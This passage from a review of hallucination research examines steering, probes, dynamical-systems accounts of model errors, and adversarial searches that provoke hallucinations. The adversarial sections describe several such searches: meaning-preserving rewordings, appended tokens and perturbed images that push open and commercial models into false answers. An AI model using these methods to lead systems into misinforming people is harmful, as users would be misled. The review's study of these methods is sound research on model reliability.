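For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe did hardly better than the source of the question alone. That would also explain why random neurons did so well, since the type of question probably affects most of the layer. If the steering directions came from the same mixture of questions, they would partly represent the difference between an exam question and a question about a research abstract, and we wouldn't expect them to correct answers.

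Those two models also had few correct answers to recover. Both got 71% of MedMCQA's questions wrong, and random guessing among its four options would get 75% wrong. The Llama results are more informative, because Llama answered most of the questions correctly and its probes worked well within the individual sets. Steering still didn't help it.

### When a significant effect makes things worse

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary probe. Steering with that feature alone had no effect on whether the model declined questions appropriately.

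Removing 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing random sets of the same size, a clear success by the usual standard for a causal test. Vicentino then had a Claude model judge the answers. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remainder, which presumably includes the refusals, fell from 30% to 23%, so the intervention made the model answer more often and invent more.

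The model was rarely correct about these entities even before the change, so there were few correct answers that the change could have made wrong. The experiment still shows that passing a random control isn't enough, because the features affected what the model did but removing them didn't make it more accurate. This resembles the results in Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities could make the models invent an answer instead of refusing.

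Results on multiple-choice questions are less dramatic. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected sparse autoencoder features at three strengths and measured how much the margin between answers changed. The change grew with each increase in strength in 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random features active on the same questions. The selected features had the clearest average response to strength, but in individual cases they behaved much like random ones. The measure also leaves out the direction of the change, so a feature that pushed the model towards the wrong answer would count as much as one that corrected it.

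### Why does steering work in other studies?

Several experiments changed hallucination rates. Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* steers selected attention heads while the model generates text. Huang reports that the method raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which is equivalent to giving each correct next token about 22% less probability (e^−0.25 ≈ 0.78).

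Speech recognition is a particularly clear case where changing the signal reduces hallucinations. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, sometimes writes words when a recording contains only noise. *AudioSAE* (2026) steered it with 100 sparse autoencoder features and cut the rate at which it falsely detected speech from 0.37 to 0.11, while the error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength, however, severely damaged Whisper's ability to recognize speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also reduced these hallucinations in two versions of Whisper and found a similar trade-off. Steering worked even in the part of the network that processes the sound before any text exists, so the problem is already detectable there.

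The goal of the intervention probably explains much of the contrast. The right output for a recording without speech is always an empty transcript. The right answer to a trivia question depends on the question, but steering adds the same vector for every question.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let r and x be the vectors that the network's final step uses to score the right and the wrong answer. The right answer's lead is (r − x)·h, and adding αw to the activation changes that lead by

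α(r − x)·w.

For Obama's birthplace, r stands for Honolulu and x for Chicago. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Honolulu" when asked where Obama worked as a community organiser. Then r stands for Chicago and x for Honolulu, so r − x is exactly reversed. If the steering vector raises the right answer's lead by 1 on the first question, it lowers that lead by 1 on the second, so no fixed vector can correct both in this way.

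Steering toward a refusal doesn't have this problem. If u is the vector for "I don't know", steering changes its lead over the wrong answer by α(u − x)·w. A vector w that points along u can raise this lead for both questions, because the desired output is the same. The same is true when Whisper should output no text, or when a model should answer "no" because a picture doesn't contain the object. In each case, steering makes the model worse on inputs that need a different response, such as real speech or pictures that do contain the object.

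The calculation leaves out the layers between the edit and the output, which can turn a fixed vector into an effect that depends on the question. For example, activating a known-entity feature makes later heads attend more to the name, so they carry over different information for each person. This kind of steering could restore a fact that the model has stored but failed to use. That fits *HACK*, where steering corrected a larger share of errors made despite knowledge (HK+) than of errors from ignorance. It also fits *MAST*, where LLaVA improved only when the directions were chosen for each question.

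Many TruthfulQA questions invite a popular misconception, and a true answer often rejects it. Making a model more sceptical in general could therefore improve many answers without supplying any particular fact. Ying and colleagues steered with truth directions on ordinary factual questions, where scepticism doesn't help, and saw changes of only a few percent in either direction.

The place and timing of the edit matter too. Huang distinguishes changing the last token of the prompt from changing every new token as the model writes. An edit to the prompt alone affects later tokens only through the stored information they read from that position. Roy and colleagues edited one layer at that position, whereas *Inference-Time Intervention* edits many attention heads at every step, and *HACK* edited 48 heads. The failures of narrow edits are therefore weak evidence about broader ones. But broader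 and stronger edits also do more damage, as the results for LLaMA-7B and Whisper show, and random controls of the same size are even more important for them.

Differences in strength are harder to compare because researchers use different units. Scaling a few dozen neurons by 3 may barely change a layer's output, while Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations. H-neurons could therefore have a small influence on ordinary errors that scaling them by 3 is too weak to reveal. Researchers could test this by scaling larger groups that include the correlated neurons and comparing the results with those from random groups that change the layer's output by the same amount. The neurons would affect the decision to answer if wrong answers turned into refusals, and would affect recall if wrong answers turned into correct ones, mostly on questions that the model gets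 right under other prompts.

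## What can inputs designed to cause hallucinations reveal?

Steering changes a network's activations directly, sometimes by more than any input would. Researchers can instead change only the input. They search for a prompt that makes the model hallucinate, pair it with a nearly identical prompt that doesn't, and compare the activations. If both prompts ask the same question, the subject, its fame and the right answer are the same in both runs, which removes several confounds that affect ordinary probes.

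Most of this research has so far done the search but not the comparison. The success rates are still useful evidence of which errors a change of input can cause without any change to the model.

### Nonsense, instructions and forced combinations

*LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) proposes that hallucinations are adversarial examples, an idea taken from image recognition, where tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Other researchers had blamed hallucination on noisy training data or overfitting. Yao and colleagues searched for prompts that made models state invented facts, using gradients to estimate how swapping each token would change the probability of a chosen output. This search often produces strings that no user would type, and a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to everyday errors.

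*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a provoked hallucination can be uninformative. If the prompt tells the model to answer falsely, a false answer only shows that the model followed instructions. If the prompt changes the problem itself, for example from "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p", the model's answer should change too.

Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested prompts that join unrelated concepts by asking six models for help with a scientific prediction method that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. A control prompt asked for a comparison of the two subjects. OpenAI's o3 then rated each response from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation). Gemini 2.5 Pro objected that science can't test tarot, and its responses scored 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1 matched elements to cards, and one of its responses scored 9. Responses to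 the fusion prompt scored significantly higher than responses to the control. Responses to a prompt about using mathematical tilings in traditional crafts scored lower than both, so Sato attributes the higher scores to the concepts being incompatible, not to their being combined.

One incompatible pair is weak evidence for that conclusion. Sato collected three responses to the fusion prompt from each model and had o3 rate each response five times. The significance tests treat all 15 ratings as independent, although they cover only three responses. The scale also counts openly speculative answers as hallucinations, even though the user had asked for speculation. If the effect is real, it seems closer to the over-compliance that Gao and colleagues attribute to H-neurons than to a factual error such as a wrong birthplace.

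### The same question in different words

*SECA* avoids these problems by requiring the new prompt to be coherent and to ask the same question. Its search tries to

maximise log P(wrong answer | reworded question)

under those two constraints. One language model proposes rewordings. The search keeps those that make the target model give the wrong answer a higher probability, and a second language model rejects any that change the meaning. To pass, the original and the rewording must imply each other, contain the same information and have the same right answer. The survivors become the starting point for the next round. The search needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients, so it also works on some commercial models.

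In one example, a model correctly answers "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" When the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model picks 8 and supports it with a chain of false equations, ending with the claim that doubling 8 gives 24.

Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection and kept only those for which all seven target models gave the right option the highest probability. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 classified its explanation as false or unfaithful to the prompt.

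Their main measure is the share of questions with at least one success in 30 tries. Because the models choose their words with some randomness, even rare errors tend to show up over that many tries, so the rates for a single try give a better idea of how much the wording matters. These figures average the published rates for 16 subjects:

| Model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
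|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | under 1% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |

A gradient search that appends nonsense to the questions succeeded on 6% and 10% of them in the two Llama models after 30 tries, which was worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The nonsense initially lowered the probability of the intended wrong answer so much that the search never raised it back to its original level.

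The results for GPT-4o-mini are the most informative. It almost never got the original questions wrong, so its right answers weren't lucky guesses, but it got about one in six wrong after they were reworded. So missing knowledge can't be the only cause of these errors. They resemble the errors despite knowledge (HK+) that Simhi and colleagues provoked with misleading prompts, except that here only the wording of the question changes.

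Some of the rewordings may have changed the question. *SECA* reports an equivalence error of zero, but it measures this error with the same model that filtered the rewordings. Two people checked a sample and agreed with only 77% and 68% of the model's decisions that a rewording was equivalent. If a third of the successes against GPT-4o-mini were invalid, the one-try success rate would fall from 18% to 12%, still far above the rate for the original questions. The invalid share could be higher, because a search for rewordings that change the answer will tend to favour those that change the question.

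The evidence is also weakest for the errors that most resemble "Chicago". Liang and colleagues found that rewording had smaller effects in several subjects that mainly require recalling facts. In GPT-4o-mini, it produced errors in 27% of single tries in mathematics but 3% in international law. The questions are also multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. A rewording that makes the model choose the wrong letter may have disrupted its reasoning or its choice between options without affecting its recall.

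The success rates also aren't evidence for one internal direction over several. The successful rewordings might all push the activations the same way, or each might disturb a different step. Liang and colleagues didn't measure activations, so their data fit both possibilities.

### When the answer is in the document

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applies the same idea to contextual hallucination, rewording only the question and keeping the document fixed. Since the document contains the information needed to answer, a lack of stored knowledge can't explain a failure. Random variation is also a less likely explanation than in *SECA*, because the models always output the most probable token.

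They adapted several search methods and tested them on five open and five commercial models, using samples of 100 examples. A version of the *SECA* search that uses only the commercial models' text caused failures on 10% to 40% of the questions about ordinary reference articles that the models had previously answered faithfully. On FaithEval, a set of documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge, it caused failures on 47% to 70% of such questions. GPT-5-mini's rate of faithful answers across all FaithEval questions fell from 72% to 22%. We would expect a higher failure rate on FaithEval if stored knowledge competes with the document, as *ReDeEP* proposes, though the two sets also differ in other ways. Larger models were more faithful on the original questions but not consistently harder to attack.

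Many of these failures are not hallucinations in the usual sense. Sharma and colleagues count a reply such as "Unable to answer" as a hallucination when the document contains the answer, but this reply withholds information rather than inventing it. Of the failures from the *SECA* search on commercial models, about 23% involved abstaining or hedging, 29% involved invalid reasoning from the document, and only 11% involved unsupported or fabricated content. If the 23% share held for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, excluding abstentions and hedges would lower its failure rate from 70% to 54%. For the open models, several of the searches were explicitly designed to elicit "Unable to answer", and 56% of the failures from the *SECA* version were abstentions.

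A wrongful refusal and an invented birthplace are opposite errors in the decision to answer, because the model has to become more willing to answer to correct the first and less willing to prevent the second. A direction fitted to a mixture of both kinds of provoked error would be hard to interpret, and steering along it might replace one error with the other.

The examples also include other kinds of error. Asked about the original purpose of a German warehouse, Gemma-3-1B correctly said it was a granary for a shipping company. Asked about "the initial intent behind" its creation, the model said the intent was to transform the technology of concrete silos. It took this from a real statement in the article, but that statement answers a different question. In another case, a document described a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. When the prompt was reworded to ask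 for a "modern biological classification", MiniMax-M2.1 called the disease a transmissible cancer, correctly recalling a fact but contradicting the document it was meant to follow. The new wording arguably asked for this, which again shows how hard it is to reword a prompt without changing its meaning.

One search method causes hallucinations by adding up to three tokens to the end of a question. When the single letter "A" was added to a question about an earthquake, Llama-3.2-1B treated the question as the start of a multiple-choice list, wrote the options itself and chose a wrong one. On FaithEval, additions of this kind caused failures on 64% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered faithfully. The added letter changes the format the model appears to continue without changing the question's meaning. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can fail when the prompt format changes,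 which suggests that format also affects the activations.

### Searches that target the network itself

*SECA* and its successor specify an output but not the internal process that produces it. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse with models that describe pictures. It targets the attention sink, a token that receives a very large share of attention from later tokens. In ordinary captions, the text after a sink matched the picture less closely than the text before it. Sinks are often punctuation marks or articles, so their meaning can't explain the attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sink gathers a partial summary of the picture and the prompt, and that the model relies on this summary instead of the picture. They attribute this to training captions that begin with a description and drift into speculation.

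Wang and colleagues' search makes small changes to a picture so that a token in the model's response becomes a stronger attention sink. Its objective is to increase the attention that later tokens give to the chosen token and to make that token's activation more similar to the average activation of the picture and prompt. The objective doesn't include false answers as a target, so any increase in hallucination is a side effect. They report increases of up to 10.9% in hallucinated sentences and 12.7% in hallucinated words. The responses stayed about the same length, so longer captions don't explain the increase. The altered pictures also affected commercial models whose internals the researchers couldn't see.

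This is better evidence for an internal cause than a success rate alone, but changing a picture affects everything the network computes from it. The altered pixels might strengthen the sink and separately make objects harder to recognise. A useful control would be to change the picture by the same amount while targeting a different internal quantity. The objective also has two parts, so the result doesn't establish attention as the cause on its own.

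*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses inputs that provoke errors to look for the components responsible. In its main experiments, the prompt's text conflicts with the picture about an object. The researchers measure hallucination as the log-likelihood of the hallucinated answer minus that of the correct one. They then copy the activation of one attention head at a time from a run without the conflict into the run with it. This lowers the measure for some heads, which were promoting the hallucination, and raises it for others, which were suppressing it. One provoked error can therefore involve components with opposing effects, and a score along one direction would show only the net result.

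*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses inputs that provoke hallucinations to find directions. It alters pictures to match hallucinated captions, then subtracts the activations for the original pictures from those for the altered ones. It extracts the main directions of these differences and removes them while the model generates text. This is close to half of the test that would connect adversarial inputs with candidate directions, but the differences presumably also reflect the new content of the altered pictures.

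### A test that runs in both directions

A full test would check both whether shifting a model's activations along a direction causes hallucinations and whether the activations shift along that direction when the model hallucinates. A limited search found no study that has done both.

For the first half, researchers would fit a direction w to a model's ordinary hallucinations, then search for equivalent rewordings that raise w·h at the last token of the question, without using the model's answers to guide the search. They would then collect the model's responses and count hallucinations, correct answers and refusals. If w matters, rewordings with high w·h should produce more hallucinations than the original questions, and those with low w·h should produce fewer. Running the same search along random directions would show how many errors come from unusual wording in general.

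The choice of direction affects what a failure would mean. In a pilot with one model and one dataset, Lee and colleagues found that steering along the difference of means steadily moved a multiple-choice score up or down, while steering along the logistic regression weights had a weaker and less regular effect. Both directions can detect hallucinations, but the first is the better candidate for a cause. It would still need to be fitted to the model's own answers, because the direction they fitted to supplied answers failed on those. The direction O'Neill and colleagues found is a candidate for summaries, although a search along it might just find prompts that discourage copying.

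A probe is a classifier, so it has its own adversarial examples. The search might raise w·h through a quirk of style unrelated to hallucination. If the error rate then stayed the same, that would show that a high score isn't enough to cause errors, but the direction could still contribute to ordinary ones.

The second half starts with rewordings that cause hallucinations, found without using w, and measures whether they raise the score. It needs to compare them with rewordings that are just as long and unusual but leave the answer correct. Suppose the original questions have an average score of 0 and the harmful rewordings score 2. If the harmless rewordings score 1.8, nearly all of the increase comes from rewording rather than hallucination. This is a realistic risk because Liang and colleagues found that their successful prompts were generally longer and more varied in vocabulary than the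 originals.

Together, the two halves separate possibilities that a probe's AUROC can't:

| High-scoring inputs cause hallucinations | Provoked hallucinations have high scores | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, for every kind | One shared direction that helps cause them |
| Yes | Only for some kinds | One cause among several |
| No | Yes | A by-product of hallucination |
| No | No | A signal specific to the data used to fit the probe |

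Researchers could then subtract each original question's activation from that of its harmful rewording and check whether the differences form groups. As with Cheraghian and colleagues' clusters, the groups would be convincing only if they predicted something the algorithm hadn't used, such as whether the error came from memory or from misreading a document, or which intervention corrects it. Such groups would be evidence for several mechanisms even if all of them raised the same score.

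Equivalent rewordings can't cover every kind of hallucination, because the model must answer at least one version of the question correctly. This excludes the question of Brenda Johnston's birthplace. When the model doesn't know the answer, the matching pair would be one prompt that makes it invent an answer and another that makes it decline. Lindsey and colleagues' two prompts about Michael Batkin, the bare sentence and the user's question, form such a pair. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) removes even the difference in wording by sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

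## When during an answer does a hallucination begin?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. Suppose it has written "Obama was born in" and gives "Honolulu" a probability of 70% and "Chicago" 30%. If it happens to pick "Chicago", the next word will probably be "Illinois". That is also false, but it follows sensibly from the text, and the network may be working normally at that point. A researcher who records the activation at "Illinois" is therefore studying an error that began earlier in the sentence.

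In 2023, Muru Zhang and four co-authors described snowballing, in which a model's early mistake leads it to make further false claims. They used questions that models tend to answer before giving reasons, such as whether a certain number is prime. When the answer was wrong, the models often justified it with claims that they could identify as false when asked about them separately. Counting each of those claims as a separate failure of recall would overstate how much information the models lack.

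The first wrong word may not have a distinctive cause inside the network either. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. Two runs on the same prompt have identical activations until they choose different tokens, so a probe on the last token of the prompt must give both the same score, even if only one hallucinates. The probe's AUROC for that prompt is exactly 0.5, and at best the probe can estimate how often the model will hallucinate. This limit disappears if the model always writes its most probable token, as in Cheang and colleagues' experiments, because the prompt then determines the whole answer.

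### Trajectories, attractors and basins

A trajectory is the path that activations take, either from one token to the next or from one layer to the next at a single token. Several researchers describe these paths with terms from dynamical systems. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small push, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Its basin is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. If two bowls sit side by side, a tiny difference in where the marble starts can decide which bowl it rolls into.

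If hallucination were an attractor, a small correction to the activations would fade and the model would return to its false answer. To show that it is one, researchers have to change the activations slightly and see whether they return. Finding that activations differ between hallucinated and sound answers isn't enough, because they could differ even if neither kind returned after a small change.

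### One prompt, two answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, by an independent researcher, tests Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 61 prompts. The model completed each prompt 20 times with some randomness, and a search for key phrases sorted the completions into correct, hallucinated and neither. Of the 61 prompts, 27 bifurcated, meaning that they produced at least two correct completions and at least two hallucinated ones. For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, three times and with Yangon, the former capital, 17 times.

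Bifurcation rates depended heavily on the kind of prompt. The paper's summary reports bifurcation for 13 of 14 prompts with a false premise (93%), such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", but for only 8 of 22 prompts about invented things (36%), such as the "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics. The paper's list of individual prompts shows bifurcation for 12 of the 14 false-premise prompts (86%), and 12 is also the count that makes the total 27. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is large with either count. Half of the prompts about invented things never produced a correct completion.

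This is evidence that the two failures develop differently. The model has presumably learned where the Amazon is, so it can either accept the false premise or contradict it. It has no facts to recall about an invented effect, so perhaps the only correct response is to question whether it exists. But part of the difference may come from the format. Qwen received sentences to continue rather than a user's questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also invented a sport for Michael Batkin when it received a bare sentence. A chat model that tends to decline questions about unfamiliar names might give mixed results on invented things too.

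The paper also reports that correct and hallucinated runs separate at the first token. Before the model writes anything, its next-token probabilities are the same in both groups. One token later, they differ sharply in 23 of 25 prompts. This is much less informative than it looks, because the researcher grouped the runs by outcome, and in a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is", the first word may already be the answer. Once two runs contain different words, their next-token probabilities will almost inevitably differ. The paper acknowledges that its method measures the consequences of the split, not how it happens.

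### Is a wrong answer harder to leave than a right one?

The paper's main claim is that it is easier to push a model into a hallucination than out of one. To test this, the researcher patched an activation from one run into another run of the same prompt, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. At the most effective layer for each direction, patching from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in 87.5% of trials, and patching the other way produced a correct answer in 33.3%. The researcher interprets the difference as evidence of a stable basin around hallucinated answers.

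Each percentage comes from only 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. When the model answered the prompts again without any patch, 10.4% of its answers were correct, which is significantly lower than 33.3% (p = 0.025). A patch from a correct run on a different prompt gave 12.5%, which isn't significantly lower by the usual standard (p = 0.056). Neither test corrects for choosing the best of 28 layers. The average correction rate across layers was 16%. If that were the true rate at every layer and the layers were independent, the best of 28 would reach 33% more than half the time.

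The controls cover only correction. The obvious control for corruption would be to patch an activation from one correct run into another, but the paper reports no such experiment. About 90% of the unpatched answers weren't correct, so if patching only made the model start afresh, most correct runs would become wrong and few wrong runs would become correct, which is the pattern the paper reports.

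The paper's results for individual layers make it possible to check this explanation. Averaged over all 28 layers, they are:

| Experiment | Ends correct | Ends hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated run, patched from a correct one | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Correct run, patched from a hallucinated one | 15% | 68% | 17% |

On average, the two experiments ended in almost the same way, regardless of which kind of run the researcher started with or which kind the patch came from. The effects of the starting run and the patch could have cancelled out, but such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. More probably, each patched run was in effect a new attempt at a prompt that the model usually gets wrong. In that case, the asymmetry reflects the choice of prompts and isn't evidence that hallucinated answers are more stable than correct ones.

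The results also vary a lot when the same measurement is repeated. Corruption at layer 20 was 87.5% in one set of trials and 58.3% in another, and correction at the same layer ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%. The paper concludes that correction needs a sustained intervention, because patching four consecutive tokens raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But patching one token reached 29.2% in another set of trials, so most of that rise could be noise.

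### How much does the prompt settle?

The activations before the first token can indicate how often a prompt will lead to hallucinations, but not which runs will hallucinate. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. Most of this correlation came from distinguishing between kinds of prompt. The probe had no predictive value among prompts about invented things or among those with a false premise. The correlation among factual prompts was 0.45, but there were only 14 of them.

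The paper also sorts the activations into five clusters and describes them as regimes that the model enters while reading the prompt. Average hallucination rates ranged from 7% in a cluster of factual prompts to 83% in one made up mostly of prompts about invented things. But the clusters largely match the researcher's own categories, which differ in wording. All the arithmetic prompts, for example, begin with "Calculate". The correlation was already 0.62 at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing. The probe may therefore be detecting little more than the type of sentence, though it could still be useful as a warning.

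To study how the prompt affects what happens later, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, cut images into patches or texts into short runs of words, shuffled the pieces, and counted how many sparse autoencoder features were active in each layer. Smaller pieces, which destroy more of the meaning, activated more features, and the increase was largest in the middle layers. This happened in both an image model and Pythia-160m, a small language model.

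Suresh and colleagues also gave the image model 1.3 million pictures of random noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. Many of the features the autoencoders learned responded to coherent groups of real photographs. Adding some of these features to the activations for 32 unrelated pictures made the model assign all 32 to the feature's category. They conclude that transformers impose familiar concepts on meaningless input, which leads to hallucination.

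The results don't fully establish this. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations, even if those activations don't represent more concepts. The features learned from noise might match real categories because the network already uses those directions for real pictures and noise activates them at random. Shuffled text is also very different from a question about Obama's birthplace.

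A third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, summarised long texts, and a separate detector scored how far each summary departed from its source. Suresh and colleagues report that the features active while the model reads the prompt reliably predict this score. If so, some of the risk of contextual hallucination is present before the model writes the first word of the summary. But the features may not cause the errors, because a difficult document could both activate unusual features and be hard to summarise. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where most of the researchers work, published an account of the research. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* claims that suppressing certain features in the middle layers significantly reduced hallucinations, but it gives no figures and no comparison with random features.

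### Do layers pull activations into a basin?

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, apply the idea of a basin to the path activations take from layer to layer. They propose averaging the model's activations at each layer over 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello". They call this average the reference state, and the basin contains all activations within a distance r of it. An activation in the basin carries little information about the prompt, so the model should produce fluent text that doesn't depend on what the user asked.

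The theory needs each layer to bring activations in the basin closer to the reference state. If every layer multiplies the distance by at most α, then after n layers

distance ≤ αⁿ × r.

With α = 0.9, ten layers reduce the distance to at most 35% of r. The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so the question is whether real layers behave this way. Cherukuri and Varshney derive

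α = L × (1 + A + F),

where L, A and F limit how much the layer's normalisation step, attention and feed-forward part can magnify a difference between two activations. They assume that L is below 1 and claim that α will also be below 1 if the basin is small enough and attention is spread evenly enough. That doesn't follow. If L is 0.9 and A and F are both 0.1, α is 1.08, and differences can grow from layer to layer.

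A second theorem concerns the number of valid answers to a task, N. It compares how widely the activations spread for factual and hallucinated outputs:

(spread of factual activations) / (spread of hallucinated activations) ≥ C × log(N + 1).

If C is constant, this lower limit rises with N, so it should be highest for summaries, which can take many valid forms. Cherukuri and Varshney measured ratios of only 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries, compared with 1.8 to 10 for questions with a single right answer. C could differ between tasks, but then the theorem is little help in predicting which tasks should have basins.

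Their detection tests also measure something different from the theory. They replace the reference state with two averages, one over hallucinated examples and one over factual examples, and score each activation by its relative distance from the two. This is a simple probe, and it would also work on marbles on a flat table. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B |
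|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 0.91–1.00 | Not tested |
| HaluEval questions | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 and 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| FEVER (true and false claims) | 0.52–0.73 | Not tested |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.51–0.68 | Not tested |

By the paper's own criterion, summaries had no basin in any of the four smaller models, and HaluEval questions had none in either of the larger ones. FEVER had none in two of the four models. According to the theory, misconceptions can't be separated from facts because the model retrieves both with confidence. The paper accordingly describes the TruthfulQA scores as close to 0.5, but its table shows much higher scores, and the larger models have the highest.

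The nearly perfect scores for questions are also doubtful evidence. The published prompts for HaluEval and MuSiQue contain an answer from the dataset, so the model appears to be processing that text rather than generating its own answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that HaluEval's wrong answers are also easy to recognise from their wording. On MuSiQue, three models reached 1.00 at their first or third layer, which suggests a superficial difference between the right and wrong answers.

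Cherukuri and Varshney then moved factual activations towards the average hallucinated one and report that hallucination became more probable, but this probability comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups of activations. Moving activations from one group towards the other will nearly always raise the classifier's score, whatever the model writes. They also made the change while a model generated text, but they used only five prompts and again scored the result with the classifier. A more relevant check measures how often activations leave the basin once they have entered it. It covers only one model and one dataset, and it has no matching test for a region of the same size around the factual average, so it can't show that hallucinated states are especially stable.

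### Three kinds of failure in GPT-2

A different proposal divides hallucinations by where the activations end up. In this taxonomy, related words form clusters in the model's activation space, and a model can fail in three ways:

- Centre-drift: a vague prompt such as "It is" gives the model little to go on, and its activations drift towards the middle of the space.
- Wrong-well convergence: an ambiguous prompt such as "The bank announced record levels of" leads the model to settle on the wrong cluster, perhaps rivers instead of money.
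- Coverage gap: a prompt such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" combines ideas that the model has never seen together, and its activations match no cluster well.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested this on GPT-2-small, which has only 124 million parameters. He wrote 15 prompts for each kind of failure and had the model continue each one for 60 tokens, then repeated the experiment 20 times with different random choices. Only the coverage-gap prompts stood out, and the difference was in vector length. The words the model chose after these prompts had longer input vectors (3.22 on average, compared with 3.11 for both other kinds). The difference from ambiguous prompts remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 14 of the 20 runs. In the last layer, however, the activations were about 3% shorter than for the other prompts, a difference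 that had the same sign in 19 runs but was rarely significant. Korun could not distinguish centre-drift from wrong-well convergence.

These differences are between prompts, and nobody checked whether the outputs were hallucinations of the intended kind. The prompt "It is" has no right answer, and GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is sensible. Korun also acknowledges that the coverage-gap prompts contain rare words. Those words probably lead to more rare words in the output, which would explain the longer input vectors without any special kind of failure.

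In a follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026), he doubled the number of prompts and rescaled the activations so that they varied equally in every direction:

new coordinate = (h − average activation)·v / √λ.

Here v is one of the main directions of variation and λ is the variance along it. This stops a few dominant directions from hiding differences in the others. Korun then measured how closely each activation matched its best cluster. The average match was highest for ambiguous prompts (0.180), lower for vague ones (0.172) and lowest for coverage gaps (0.168), which is the order the taxonomy predicts.

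Even with whitening, centre-drift and wrong-well convergence were hard to tell apart. After correction for multiple tests, they differed significantly in only 3 of 20 runs, which Korun calls no more than a hint. The clearest difference, between wrong-well convergence and coverage gaps, was significant in only eight runs. He suggests that GPT-2 is too small to represent the difference between drifting and settling on the wrong meaning. That difference may also not exist, and only tests on larger models could settle which explanation is right.

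The follow-up also shows how easily such results can mislead. Another measure had separated centre-drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with the original 15 prompts of each kind, but it did so in only one run with 30 prompts. All 20 runs used the same prompts, so their agreement showed only that the result didn't depend on the model's random choices. Counting each token as an independent observation can also mislead. When Korun did this with the 60 tokens from one prompt, significant results became 4 to 16 times as common. Tokens in the same answer depend on each other, so any study of trajectories has to count prompts rather than tokens.

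### Bursts of change across layers

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, follow activations through the layers without assuming any basins. They measure how far the activation moves and turns at each layer, looking only at the directions that separate the leading candidate for the next word from a few close alternatives. A small neural network then uses these measurements to predict whether an answer is hallucinated.

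They tested five open models on HaluEval prompts. The models wrote their own answers, which avoids the problem of supplied text. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the answers. AUROC was 0.62 to 0.76 for question answering, 0.58 to 0.63 for summaries, and 0.52 to 0.58 for dialogue. In question answering, hallucinations often came with a burst, an unusually large movement within a few layers. In other hallucinations, the movement was spread over the later layers and looked much like the movement in sound answers.

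Bursts and diffuse movement occur in sound answers as well as hallucinated ones. In dialogue with Qwen2.5, 12.9% of hallucinated answers and 9.7% of sound ones showed an early burst. In summaries, correct alarms and false alarms often had the same burst. The two patterns may therefore reflect how a model settles on any word, true or false, rather than two mechanisms of hallucination.

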